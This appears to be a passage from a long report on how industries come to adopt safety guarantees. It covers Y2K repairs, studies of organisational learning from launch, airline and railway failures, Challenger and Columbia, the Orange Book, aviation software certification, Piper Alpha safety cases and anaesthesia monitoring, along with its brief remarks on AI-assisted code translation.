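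Ladybird was a favourable case because the old and new versions had to produce identical output, and tens of thousands of existing tests could expose a difference. Code with few tests would be much riskier to translate, because an AI system could remove a memory error but introduce a logic error that nobody notices. Larger translation projects are still only goals. In December 2025, a senior Microsoft engineer described a goal of eliminating all the company's C and C++ by 2030 with AI's help, then clarified that this was a research project and that Microsoft was not rewriting Windows this way.

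### The year 2000 problem

Many early programs stored a year as two digits to save memory, which was expensive. A program that calculated the age of someone born in 1965 would work in 1999, when 99 − 65 gave 34, but in 2000 it would calculate 00 − 65 and get −65. Fixing this required no new technique, but companies had to find and correct every date in their programs and test the result. Many hired outsiders to check the work.

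The American computer scientist Bob Bemer publicly warned about the problem in 1971, with little effect. A manager at the time had some reason to ignore him. At an interest rate of 7%, a $1 million loss in 2000 was equivalent to about $140,000 in 1971, and the company would probably have replaced the program before 2000. By 1996 the same loss was equivalent to about $760,000, and many of the old programs were still running. Most companies began serious work only in the second half of the 1990s.

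Everyone knew when the failure would come, so managers could not delay in the hope of another year without one. The deadline also could not be moved, unlike the one Congress later set for positive train control.

It was also fairly clear who would pay. A company whose billing system failed would lose its own revenue, and a supplier could not easily argue in court that the year 2000 problem was unforeseeable. Produce Palace, a grocery shop in Michigan, sued the supplier of its cash registers in 1997 because they crashed when customers used credit cards that expired in 2000. The supplier settled for $250,000. American regulators told listed companies to disclose how well prepared they were, and examiners checked the banks. In 1999 Congress limited lawsuits over the problem, partly by giving suppliers time to make repairs before a customer could sue, but by then most large companies were well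 into the work.

Estimates of the worldwide cost ranged from $300 billion to $600 billion, with about $100 billion in the United States. When the day came, very little went wrong. One of the more serious failures was at a hospital laboratory in Sheffield, England, where a program miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and so gave 154 of them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Staff did not discover the fault until May.

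People still disagree about whether the quiet new year showed that the spending was justified or unnecessary. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued that much of the money was wasted. Countries such as Italy had done far less than Britain, Australia or the United States, and many small businesses had done almost nothing, yet they too had few serious problems. He thought many organisations could have waited and repaired whatever broke.

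Martyn Thomas, a British software engineer who had led year 2000 work for the consultancy Deloitte, argued that there were no disasters because engineers had found and corrected many faults that would have stopped important systems. He had earned his living from this work, but he had also seen the faults. The comparison with Italy is also weaker than it looks, because countries that started late could learn from those that had started early. They also used many of the same products, which companies such as IBM and Microsoft had already corrected at other customers' expense.

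Both men can be right about different systems. A bank that could not calculate interest or process payments for a week might not have survived, so it made sense to check those programs line by line. An office whose printer put the wrong date on a letter could have fixed it in January. The deadline and the threat of lawsuits pushed both the bank and the office to act, but gave managers little reason to work out which checks were worth their cost, since spending too much was far less risky for them than spending too little.

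## Do failures teach industries more than arguments do?

American railways put off automatic train control until after a crash that killed 25 people, while Amazon took up TLA+ because one engineer thought it would find bugs. Cases like these can't show which pattern is more common, because people usually write about cases where something changed. Several researchers have instead followed whole industries over many years to see whether organisations became safer after their own failures or those of other organisations.

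### Rockets, airlines and railways

Space launches are useful for studying how organisations learn because they fail fairly often and failures are hard to hide. In *Failing to Learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) concluded that launch organisations learn more from failures than from successes. They analysed more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed, according to strategy+business' summary of the study, *Making the Most of Failure*. Organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later than those that had not. The researchers found little significant learning from success but did not rule it out in other settings, according to University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010).

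They also estimated how quickly organisations forget. After a year, organisations kept 89% of what they had learned from failures but only 34% of what they had learned from successes. If those rates held, half the knowledge from a failure would be gone in about six years, and half the knowledge from a success in less than eight months. The percentages are estimates of how much weight a statistical model should give to older launches when it predicts later ones, not a test of what the engineers remembered.

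In *Learning from Complexity* (2002), Haunschild and Sullivan studied 310 American airlines, which had 1,346 accidents and serious incidents between 1983 and 1997. The airlines averaged about four events per 100,000 departures, and each additional event in an airline's previous three years lowered its later rate by only 0.04, or about 1% of that average. Their model gave full weight to events from the last year, two-thirds to those from the year before, and one-third to those from the year before that. This fitted the data better than using only the last year or counting every event since 1983, which suggests that airlines gradually lose what they learn from failures.

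The variety of causes mattered much more than the number of events. When the causes of an airline's past events were one standard deviation more varied, it later had about 1.7 fewer events per 100,000 departures, a difference equal to 40% of the average rate. An airline executive gave the researchers an example of how this might work. Within a year, one of the airline's pilots took off without de-icing the plane, and a maintenance crew forgot to replace covers on two engines, which then lost their oil. Managers could have blamed the individuals if only one of these accidents had happened, but the two together led them to see that pressure to depart on time had contributed to both.

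The airline results do not show that airlines learn more from severe failures than from small ones. Airlines with more severe past events went on to have more events overall, perhaps because badly run airlines have accidents that are both severe and frequent. The pattern was the opposite among airlines with fairly uniform fleets. In the launch industry, Madsen and Desai found that the size of a failure affected how much organisations learned, and that they learned little from small failures and near misses.

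It is harder to tell how much companies learn from other companies' failures. Haunschild and Sullivan found that airlines with varied fleets became safer as the whole industry gained experience, while those with uniform fleets did not. But they measured industry experience by the total distance all airlines had flown, which rose over the same period that aircraft improved and regulation changed. Even in an industry with a good safety record, an airline may not act on what others learn. After the Concorde crash in 2000, investigators found that British Airways had recommended changes to the aircraft's water deflector in 1995 and that Air France had not made them.

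Baum and Dahlin (2007), in *Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes*, analysed the accident costs of the largest American freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. Railroads benefited more from their own experience when their accident rates were close to the level they aimed for, and more from other railroads' experience when their rates were far from it.

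Dahlin and Baum's later chapter, *My Accident or Yours?*, distinguishes four ways of learning from accidents. A company can analyse its own accidents, copy what other companies did after theirs, follow an investigator's recommendations about a particular accident, or comply with rules that a regulator bases on many accidents. Companies don't reliably do even the first. *Learning From Software Failures* (Anandayuvaraj, Singla and colleagues, 2025) notes that software organisations vary widely in whether they review failures and in how well those reviews work. The last two ways of learning make it hard to separate the influence of failures from that of arguments, because an accident report is itself an argument about what an industry should do.

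### Learning that appears in random data

Some of the learning reported in these studies may not be real. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, simulated records of 1,000 attempts in which each attempt had the same 1% chance of failing, so nobody could have learned anything. They then applied a common method that predicts each outcome from the numbers of earlier successes and failures. For one record, it produced a statistically significant estimate that each earlier failure cut the risk of another by 3.1 percentage points, three times the entire risk.

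We can see why by dividing such a record into pieces that each end with a failure. Within a piece, the number of earlier failures stays the same while the number of earlier successes rises, so the failure always comes when there have been the most successes. Successes therefore seem to make failure more likely. But the risk does not rise over the record as a whole, so the estimated effect of failures has to offset this, which makes each failure seem to reduce the risk. Using running totals in this way also makes the usual significance test unreliable. In the simulations, a nonexistent effect came out as statistically significant about half the time, instead of the intended 5%.

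Bennett and Snyder then looked at liver transplants in the United States from 1989 to 2011. With the common method, hospitals appeared to learn from cases in which a patient died within a day of surgery. But when the researchers replaced the real outcomes with random ones, the apparent learning was twice as large. To avoid both problems, they then checked whether a death affected the risk of death in the next few operations at the same hospital. The next patient's risk rose by about 0.7 percentage points from an average of 1.1%. Deaths further back made no clear difference.

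This is evidence only against quick learning. The hospitals carried out a transplant every nine days on average, so the ten operations the researchers followed spanned about three months. The researchers could have missed an improvement that took a year to introduce.

Bennett and Snyder list all three industry studies among those that use similar models, but do not claim to refute them. The launch study looks most vulnerable to their criticism, because it relies on running totals of successes and failures. The airline study uses a three-year window, which is close to the remedy Bennett and Snyder recommend. Their criticism also does not obviously explain why varied causes should matter.

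The overall record of space launches also shows little sign of learning. *Analysis of the Causes and Consequences of Launch Failures* (Todd, Feast and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than 5% of orbital launches still fail and that the rate has not improved significantly in fifty years. Individual organisations may still have improved, because new companies and rockets keep joining the industry and raising the average failure rate. If so, newcomers have not benefited much from what established organisations learned.

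### Challenger and Columbia

NASA had strong reason to learn from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a booster joint in cold weather. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) points out that some people at NASA and its contractors already knew of this danger. Seals had come back damaged from earlier flights, and each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable, a process the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the "normalization of deviance".

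NASA redesigned the joint, which never caused another accident. But in February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing another crew of seven. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come loose and hit the wing. Foam had come off on many earlier flights, and people at NASA had grown used to it. The year before, foam had damaged a booster on the shuttle Atlantis, but the mission succeeded and NASA barely investigated. After Columbia, investigators went through 30,000 documents, interviewed more than 200 people and recommended 29 changes.

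If NASA had forgotten at Madsen and Desai's rate throughout the 17 years between Challenger and Columbia, it would have kept only 14% of what it learned from the first accident. But it forgot some lessons more than others, since it still knew how to build a safe joint after it had forgotten that surviving a problem does not make the problem safe. NASA's two accidents had different technical causes but a similar organisational cause. The same was true of the airline with the de-icing accident, though its two accidents happened within a year of each other.

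NASA could have learned much of what Columbia taught it about foam from Atlantis, without any deaths. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) describes a study, co-written by Madsen, of problems on two decades of uncrewed NASA flights. Staff were more likely to report near misses when NASA put more emphasis on safety relative to other goals. An organisation that neglects safety is therefore likely to miss the warnings that come before anyone is harmed.

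### How a disaster turns into a rule

When a failure leads to a law, the politicians who pass it may know little about the technology. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain how politicians come to adopt a particular measure. He drew on 247 interviews about health and transport policy in Washington in the late 1970s.

Kingdon found that problems, solutions and politics develop largely separately. Officials notice a problem because of a crisis or a worrying statistic. Specialists may have spent years working on solutions, often without a particular crisis in mind. Elections and shifts in public mood change what politicians are willing to support. Occasionally all three come together in what he called a policy window, and advocates with a proposal ready can get it adopted. The window soon closes because attention moves elsewhere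 or politicians feel they have dealt with the problem.

In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, studied focusing events, which are sudden, visible and harmful events that draw public and political attention to a problem and can open such a window. He compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that their effects differed. After earthquakes, an organised group of scientists and engineers pressed for prevention. Hurricanes had no comparable group, and Congress mostly debated relief for the victims.

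The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill off Alaska in 1989 fits both accounts. Congress had argued about oil-spill laws for more than a decade, and American officials had proposed double bottoms for tankers in the 1970s. In 1990, Congress required new tankers to have double hulls.

Kingdon would be wrong if governments often adopted measures that nobody had worked out before the crisis, or if ready-made proposals were just as likely to succeed in quiet times. Birkland would be wrong if large, sudden accidents attracted no more attention than other problems, or if the extra attention made reform no more likely. But neither theory can be disproved if researchers identify a window or a focusing event only by the reform that followed it. A fair test would have to select events by the harm they did, before looking at how governments responded.

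Together, the theories suggest that failures determine when an industry adopts a guarantee and earlier arguments determine which one. American drug law fits the first part well but only partly fits the second. After the thalidomide disaster, Congress kept only part of what Senator Kefauver had argued for and added a rule on patients' consent, so the failure also influenced which measures it chose.

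A ready solution may also go unused if lawmakers don't understand it, which may be why the American boiler law of 1838 did not require pressure tests. The Paris metro, Amazon and Google show that a failure doesn't always determine when an industry adopts a technical safety guarantee.

### Disasters that changed nothing

A law that follows a serious accident might have passed at that time anyway. Suppose serious accidents happen at random in an industry, once a year on average. A law passed on an arbitrary date then has a 63% chance (1 − e⁻¹) of coming within a year after an accident. With three accidents a year, the chance is 95%. At that rate, a historian could find a recent accident before almost any law, even if accidents had no influence on legislators.

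Train control shows how case studies can overstate or understate the influence of accidents. The NTSB counted about three accidents a year that the technology would have prevented, so a law passed at almost any time would have come soon after one. The 2008 law, however, came within weeks of an unusually deadly crash, which is much harder to attribute to chance. Only one of the preventable accidents led directly to a national requirement, so someone who studied a few of the others might have concluded that railway accidents change very little.

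The same problem can affect statistical studies. Haunschild and Sullivan could not measure the variety of causes for airlines with no events in the previous three years, which ruled out about a third of their yearly observations. They used a statistical correction for this, but their main results still describe airlines with recent events. Such a study could easily miss an airline that avoided accidents because its managers listened to a good argument.

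A better comparison would start with every serious accident in an industry and record how often a new requirement followed. It would also count the requirements introduced in periods without accidents. Without those two figures, the case histories show that a failure can lead to adoption, but not how often it does.

### California's wildfire rules

Three companies supply most of California's electricity, and fires started by utility equipment have killed hundreds of people. Joseph (2023), in *Case study: Safety standards on California utilities to prevent wildfires*, estimates that once the danger was clear and growing, it took roughly five to ten years, or more, for the state to have standards that made a real difference at all three companies. Joseph wrote the study to inform possible safety standards for AI companies, and spent about 65 hours on research, interviews and writing.

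San Diego Gas and Electric improved its fire prevention after residents sued it over a destructive fire in 2007. Pacific Gas and Electric, a larger utility in the same state, could see what had happened but was much less willing to support stricter rules. In November 2018 its equipment started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people, and the company filed for bankruptcy within three months. Joseph found that utilities did not seem to take the worst fires seriously enough until they had experienced one themselves, even though such fires threatened their profits. Regulators also generally did not impose much stricter standards on a utility until it had caused a disaster.

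Part of the delay came after politicians had decided to act. The regulators lacked the capacity and the will to overrule most of the utilities until legislation began to demand stricter regulation, particularly from 2017. They then needed several years to build expertise. For the first year or two under the new system, they approved safety plans with serious deficiencies on the condition that the utilities improve.

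The state now issues safety certificates to utilities that meet several conditions, including an approved yearly plan for preventing fires and executive pay that depends partly on safety. But refusing a certificate could weaken a utility's finances and raise electricity prices, so regulators may hesitate to refuse one. The experts Joseph interviewed thought that court-established liability for damages influenced the companies far more than official penalties did.

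Earlier arguments helped shape the rules. Activists had little success at first, but their proposals appear to have become the basis for later standards. Regulators also judged other utilities' plans against practices that San Diego Gas and Electric had adopted voluntarily. This supports the idea that advocates should prepare proposals before anyone wants them, although the evidence for the activists' influence is largely Joseph's impression. The fires also show the harm in waiting for experience, because one company's disaster did not lead its neighbour to prevent the next.

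### The earlier cases compared

In the table below, the adoption lag for a single company ends when regular use began inside that company. The starting dates are approximate. The longest delays, for factory boilers, steamboats and train control, occurred where passengers, crews or workers suffered most of the harm. But companies also put off the year 2000 repairs for about 25 years, even though they would have paid for most of the failures themselves. All ten cases ended in adoption, so they may make both failures and arguments look more effective than they usually are.

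| Case | Trigger | Technique ready beforehand? | Who paid for failure | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic circuits at Intel | Pentium bug, 1994 | Partly | Intel | More than 10 years |
| Steamboat boilers | Explosions before the 1852 law | Yes | Passengers and crew | About 30 years |
| Factory boilers | Brockton explosion, 1905 | Yes | Mostly workers | Nearly a century |
| Positive train control | Chatsworth crash, 2008 | Yes | Mostly passengers and crew | About 30 years |
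| Safety evidence for drugs | Sulfanilamide deaths, 1937 | Yes | Patients | At least 5 years |
| Proof that drugs work | Thalidomide, 1962 | Yes | Patients and their children | 14 years |
| Paris train software | Need to run more trains | Partly | No failure; passengers and the operator at risk | 12 years from first use to a European recommendation |
| TLA+ at Amazon | An engineer's concern about bugs | Yes | Amazon and its customers | 3 years from first trial to seven teams |
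| Rust in Android | Repeated security bugs | Yes | Users and Google | 6 years |
| Year 2000 repairs | Fixed deadline | Yes | Mostly the companies themselves | About 25 years from the first public warning |

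## How have regulators, standards and insurers sped up or slowed adoption?

An insurer sped up the adoption of safer boilers by refusing to cover dangerous ones, and Congress did the same for train control by making it compulsory. Other official measures have slowed adoption, including one intended to promote mathematical proof. Rules, standards and premiums all change what a guarantee costs a company or what the company gets in return, so their effect depends on who pays for the evidence, who checks it and whether anyone buys the result.

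### The Orange Book

In 1983 the US Department of Defense published criteria for grading computer security that became known as the Orange Book. The department wanted machines that people with different security clearances could share without leaking secrets to one another. Few companies sold such machines, and buyers could not tell whether the machines worked. Lipner (2015) recounts in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* that officials expected manufacturers to earn a modest grade quickly and then work up to higher ones.

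The criteria graded computer systems from D, the lowest, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. At C2, a system had to control who could open each file and record who did. From B1 upwards, it also had to label information by classification and stop programs from copying secret data to places where uncleared people could read it. A1 required much the same protection as B3 but stronger evidence of it, including a formal specification and a proof that the design obeyed the security policy. *The Orange Book* (National Research Council, 1991) notes that the criteria became a military standard, which made them mandatory for defence systems.

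Even A1 did not require a proof of the code. In the early 1980s, a specialist could verify about two to six lines of code a day, and there were probably fewer than 200 such specialists, according to MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Computer Security and the U.S. Military*. At that speed, verifying a 50,000-line system would take roughly 40 to 110 person-years. Robert Boyer and J Moore, who built theorem provers, called it a "travesty of mathematical proof" to verify a design and then trust a program that nobody had checked against it. Peter Neumann, a security researcher, replied that proofs about code were irrelevant if the specification was wrong, and that by the time anyone had proved a whole system, its maker would be selling a later version.

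The best record of what A1 cost comes from LOCK, a secure operating-system core that Honeywell and its spin-off Secure Computing developed for the government between 1987 and 1992 for about $23 million. Staff had to log their hours by task, and Smith (2001) added them up in *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System*. Writing the security-critical software took 64,448 hours. The formal specifications, the proofs and the comparison with the code took another 37,581 hours, adding 58% to the cost of that software. Together, this work and the extra checks on an encryption unit added 26% to the cost of developing the whole system.

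The formal work found 68% of the flaws detected in LOCK's critical security mechanisms. Secure Computing then turned LOCK into a mail system for military sites, and formal work could have detected only 14% of the flaws found in that project. The formal specification covered confidentiality but left out many of the customers' other needs, such as speed and reliability.

Companies could budget for the extra work, but not easily for the government's evaluation. Around 1990 the evaluation centre, part of the National Security Agency, completed about five evaluations a year. According to the National Academies' *Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well*, companies took three to six years to bring out a product, and the grade often arrived after a newer product had replaced the one being graded. Blacker, a set of devices for protecting a military network, received its A1 grade in 1991 after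 a five-year evaluation.

The outcome of an evaluation was also uncertain. A draft of the criteria had named IBM's RACF, a security add-on for mainframes, as a candidate for a C2 rating, but in 1984 RACF received only the lower C1 rating. Companies and evaluators disagreed about which parts of a system the rules covered. In 1988 one evaluator defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". Lipner reports that companies hired people to write design documents for the evaluators, and that the companies' own developers did not use these documents.

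Secure Computing, a young company short of money, decided it could not risk an A1 evaluation. It gave its specifications and proofs directly to customers, who found them useful, even without a certificate, when deciding whether to approve the mail system for classified work.

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), then a leading computer maker, conceived a secure kernel for its VAX computers in 1981, had a prototype running by 1984 and began full trials with outside users in late 1989. The developers were confident that it could earn an A1 security rating. By then the hardware was slow for its price, the kernel did not support the common Ethernet network, and customers were moving from shared computers to individual workstations. Export controls on the top ratings would also have hindered sales, even to NATO allies. DEC cancelled the project in 1990 because it expected to lose money on every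 further year of work.

Lipner was the manager who cancelled it, so he had a stake in the matter when he later criticized the Orange Book, but Honeywell's experience supports his criticism. Honeywell's SCOMP was the first system to reach A1, but MacKenzie and Pottinger report that the company sold fewer than 30 of the original version and never broke even. When Honeywell planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 system would enlarge the market by at most 5% compared with a B3 system, and the company aimed for B3.

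The government had not backed its demand for secure products with orders. In a sample of 30 government requests for bids from 1989, 13 required suppliers to follow official security standards and five had no security requirements. Agencies that were supposed to buy graded products tended to buy whatever was available and met their needs. The Air Force, for example, adopted Sybase's secure database before the criteria for grading databases were final.

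Banks were no substitute for military buyers because they worried more about people altering data than reading it, and had no use for military classifications. The Orange Book tied the strongest evidence to protection for classified information, so a customer who wanted a simple system with a strong proof had no suitable grade to ask for. European governments later separated the strength of evidence from the type of protection.

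By 1998 the evaluators had completed 76 evaluations, counting repeats for new versions. Thirty-two were at C2 and only four at A1. A 1987 policy that told agencies to use C2 systems by 1992 worked far better than promoting A1 had, because manufacturers could usually bring their ordinary products up to C2. Lipner doubts that even this was worth the cost, since manufacturers might have added the same features anyway. In 2014 the scheme's American successor concluded that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their expense.

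The STU-III, a secure telephone from the same period, shows that government demand can speed adoption. The National Security Agency involved manufacturers in the design, and three of them had products on sale within three years of receiving contracts. The price of a secure line fell from over $10,000 to about $2,000. The Defense Department bought several thousand of the telephones in 1990 and lent most of them to its contractors, which mattered because a secure call requires one at both ends.

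Demanding proof can lead companies to supply it when whoever demands it also buys in quantity and judges the evidence while the product is still current. The Paris transport operator did both. Without orders, the same demand makes the guaranteed product more expensive than its rivals and later to market, and its poor sales then discourage the next company from trying.

### Aircraft software

Makers of airliners have a stronger reason to pay for evidence, because they cannot sell an aircraft until the authorities approve it. From 1992 they usually sought approval for software by following the standard DO-178B. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy, Ledinot and colleagues, 2013) explains that DO-178B puts most of its emphasis on verification. The standard sets more objectives for software whose failure could do more harm. Verification makes up more than half the cost of developing aircraft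 software, so a company could save a good deal if proof can replace tests.

DO-178B allowed proof, but *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011) describes it as an "alternate method" for which a company had to persuade the certification authority to give credit. If the authority refused, the company had to pay for the usual tests as well.

Suppose that tests cost $1 million and a proof that could replace them costs $800,000. A company that is sure the authority will accept the proof in place of the tests saves $200,000. If the company thinks the chance of acceptance is q, its expected cost is $800,000 + (1 − q) × $1 million, because it must still run the tests if the proof is rejected. This is below $1 million only when q is above 80%. A company less confident than that would expect to spend more by trying the proof, even if the authority would have accepted it. These figures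 are illustrative, but they show how uncertainty about a rule can stop a company from using a technique that the rule permits.

Airbus took the risk of using formal proof long before the rule changed. *Applying Formal Proof Techniques to Avionics Software* described early work in 1999 with Caveat, a tool for proving properties of C programs. *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* (Souyris, Wiels and colleagues) reports that Airbus built several formal tools into its development process from 2001. For a critical program on the A380 airliner, Airbus used Caveat in place of unit tests. The trade magazine Military Embedded Systems gives the date as 2002, while *From 80% to 99%* (Correnson, 2017) gives it as 2005.

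Engineers specified and proved each small piece of code, much as the developers of the Paris train software had done, and helped the tool when it got stuck. Duprat, Favre-Felix and Souyris (2006) stress in *Formal Verification Workbench for Airbus Avionics Software* that this affected only the design phase and the checking of units in the development process. Airbus could therefore adopt proof without asking everyone on the project to work differently.

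Moy and colleagues report that replacing tests with proof was cost-effective for both Airbus and Dassault Aviation because it made maintenance easier and saved time on repeated work. Other practitioners complained that small edits break their proofs. Airbus probably had less trouble with this because it proved small units with a largely automatic tool, so engineers could rerun most proofs after a change. The assessment comes from engineers at the two manufacturers and a tool supplier, among others. It is good evidence that the method was cost-effective, but it describes the savings too generally for another company to use it to predict a budget.

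The revised standard, DO-178C, appeared in late 2011 after six years of work. Its supplement on formal methods, DO-333, lets developers replace certain tests with proof without having to argue each time that proof is acceptable in principle. Brown, Delseny and colleagues, who helped to draft it, wanted formal methods to become a recognised approach. The drafting group included two Airbus engineers and staff from Dassault, NASA and the American and European aviation authorities. The new rules came as much as a decade after the practice began, and they mainly helped companies that lacked Airbus's experience and standing with the regulator.

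A company that replaces its unit tests with proofs must also replace the other checks those tests provided. By measuring which parts of a program their tests run, testers can find code that no requirement calls for. A proof that the program meets every requirement could miss such code, so DO-333 adds objectives to cover this gap. A proof about source code also may not hold for the software on the aircraft if the compiler introduces a mistake. Military Embedded Systems describes one check for users of SPARK, a language that supports proof. They write the specification into the program as executable statements, run the integration tests with and without them, and confirm that the outputs match.

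Accepting proofs in place of tests works best when engineers would otherwise have to repeat the same tests many times. It would do harm if authorities also stopped requiring tests of the complete system on real hardware.

### Safety equipment for small aircraft

Approval requirements can also keep safety equipment out of use. In the United States, owners of factory-built light aircraft can generally install equipment permanently only if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has approved it, even if the aircraft may legally fly without it. Owners of amateur-built aircraft have much more freedom. For years they could buy modern electronic instruments that owners of factory-built aircraft could get only at a much higher price, or not at all.

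One such instrument is the angle-of-attack indicator, which shows a pilot how close the wing is to stalling. Loss of control, often after a stall, is the leading cause of fatal accidents in American private flying. Military pilots had used the indicators for decades, but few light aircraft had one. The manufacturer had to recover the cost of approval from a small number of sales. If approval costs $500,000 and 500 owners buy the device, each pays $1,000 towards approval. If the higher price deters half of them, the remaining buyers each pay $2,000.

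In February 2014 the FAA let makers of angle-of-attack indicators certify for themselves that their designs met an industry standard and apply to a single office. In March 2016 it extended a similar approach to other "non-required safety enhancing equipment", including terrain warnings, carbon monoxide detectors and some autopilots. Manufacturers could propose which standard to build to, including their own. The FAA would approve the equipment if it was likely to make flying safer and its failure would not create a serious new danger.

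A weaker standard can protect more people if it lowers the price. Suppose that out of 1,000 aircraft owners, 100 would buy an expensive indicator that works 99.9% of the time, and 400 would buy a cheaper one that works 95% of the time. At any moment, about 100 aircraft would have a working indicator in the first case. In the second, about 380 would have a working indicator and 20 would have a faulty one. A faulty indicator that goes blank leaves the pilot no worse off than before, but one that shows a safe reading when the wing is about to stall could cause the accident it was meant to prevent. The relaxed approach therefore suits extra equipment better than instruments that pilots cannot do without.

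The change made approval easier, but its effect on deaths is hard to detect. American general aviation, which includes private flying, had about one fatal accident per 100,000 flight hours both just before and just after the policy. Owners replace equipment slowly, and a new indicator helps only pilots who watch it and react correctly. An improvement among the aircraft that received new equipment also might not show up in the national rate. Comparing similar aircraft with and without the equipment would be more informative, if the comparison accounted for the possibility that careful pilots are more likely to buy it.

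### Offshore safety cases after Piper Alpha

The FAA reduced the evidence that companies had to produce, whereas Britain required much more from offshore oil companies. On 6 July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea started a pump without knowing that another crew had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded. Two neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil into the shared pipeline, and the fire spread until large gas pipelines burst. The disaster killed 167 people.

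A government inspector had visited the platform the month before and found little wrong. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded in 1990 that such inspections were superficial and that detailed rules encouraged companies to comply without thinking about the dangers of their own platforms. He recommended requiring each operator to write a safety case that identified what could cause a major accident, explained how the operator controlled those risks, and showed that people could shelter from a fire long enough to escape.

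The regulations came into force in 1993, and from November 1995 every existing installation needed a safety case accepted by the Health and Safety Executive, the national safety regulator, to operate. Feakins and colleagues call this kind of regulation goal-setting. The regulator says what the operator must achieve, and the operator argues that its own methods achieve it. Operators can therefore adopt a new technique as soon as someone can justify it, without waiting for a committee to revise a rule.

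No accident on the scale of Piper Alpha has happened on a British platform since, but this is weaker evidence for safety cases than it seems. If safety cases had changed nothing and the chance of such an accident were one in 20 each year, there would still be an 18% chance (0.95³³) of having none from 1993 to 2026. Large leaks of oil and gas are more common, so they are better evidence. They fell substantially over the two decades after the regulations, but the companies had already spent heavily on improvements before they had to submit their safety cases. In 1989 the government had also ordered them to fit emergency valves on pipelines close to the platforms. This was a detailed rule of the older kind, and it addressed one of the main reasons the fire on Piper Alpha grew so large.

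An accepted safety case did not guarantee that operators maintained the equipment it described. Between 2004 and 2007 the regulator inspected nearly 100 offshore installations, all operating under safety cases, and found widespread weaknesses in how companies maintained safety-critical equipment.

A safety case can become a paperwork exercise, as it did for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably reached a hot pipe, a danger that the aircraft's recent safety case should have exposed. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who reviewed the accident for the government, found in 2009 that the people preparing the case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as a formality. The contractor, BAE Systems, handed over the case with more than 40% of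 the hazards it listed still unresolved.

According to Nancy Leveson, people who have to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and pay less attention to other evidence. She proposed that they try to show that it is unsafe instead. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" for a similar reason. Feakins and colleagues point out that the Ministry of Defence reviewed that idea and rejected it. They also cite a 2008 warning about safety case "shelf-ware", documents that nobody opens after the regulator has accepted them.

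Placing the burden of proof on the operator makes sense when the operator knows far more about its system than any inspector could. But the regulator must understand the operator's argument well enough to find its gaps, and be willing to stop the operation if those gaps are serious. The Californian regulators who at first approved deficient wildfire plans had trouble with both. If the regulator cannot refuse, an operator can get the same permission with a poor case as with a good one that costs more to prepare.

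### Anaesthesia and malpractice insurance

An insurer can respond more gradually than a regulator, by changing its premiums. In the early 1980s, American anaesthetists paid some of the highest malpractice premiums of any doctors. A patient under anaesthesia often cannot breathe without help, and a disconnected tube can cause brain damage within minutes. Staff relied heavily on watching the patient's colour and chest movements, which show trouble late.

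Two devices that gave earlier warning were practical by the early 1980s. A pulse oximeter shines light through a finger to estimate how much oxygen the blood carries. A capnograph measures carbon dioxide in the patient's breath, which shows whether the breathing tube is in the windpipe. Specialists later reviewed 1,097 insurance claims and judged that better monitoring could have prevented about a third of the injuries. Those injuries were much more expensive to settle than the others.

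Harvard's teaching hospitals had a particular reason to make anaesthesia safer because they owned their insurer. Anaesthetists were about 3% of the doctors it covered but accounted for about 12% of what it paid out. In 1985 the hospitals adopted minimum standards for monitoring. The American Society of Anesthesiologists issued national standards the next year and required pulse oximetry from 1990. Some insurers offered discounts to anaesthetists who used the new monitors. Between 1985 and the early 2000s, anaesthetists' average premiums fell by roughly two-fifths after inflation.

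Pressure also came from a 1982 television documentary that alarmed the public about deaths under anaesthesia, and from leading anaesthetists who had been campaigning for safer practice. Training and drugs also improved over the same years. It is therefore hard to say how much of the change insurers caused, or how much of the fall in premiums the monitors caused.

The Harvard anaesthetist John Eichhorn published the hospitals' own results in 1989. Among relatively healthy patients, anaesthesia caused ten serious accidents in about 757,000 operations before the standards, and one in about 244,000 after them. The fall of more than two-thirds in the accident rate is encouraging, but luck could explain it. About 24% of the operations came after the change, so even if the risk had stayed the same throughout, there would have been a 21% chance that no more than one of the 11 accidents fell in that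 period.

In 1993 the Danish anaesthetist Jakob Møller and his colleagues published a much more rigorous study, in which they randomly assigned 20,802 patients at five hospitals to surgery with or without pulse oximetry. Staff with oximeters detected low oxygen about 19 times as often and responded to it. Yet about 10% of their patients had complications after surgery, compared with 9.4% of the others, and the two groups had similar numbers of deaths. By then the monitors were already standard in the United States.

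This result is strong evidence that oximeters do little to prevent common complications, but it is almost no evidence about the rare accidents that had worried the insurers. At Harvard's earlier rate of one accident in 75,700 operations, the 10,000 or so Danish patients without an oximeter would have had 0.14 accidents on average, so even a device that prevented every accident would have made no visible difference.

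Under a standard formula and at the usual significance level, a trial needs about 47/p patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that a device halves a small risk p. For a risk of one in 75,700, that is about 3.6 million patients with the device and 3.6 million without it.

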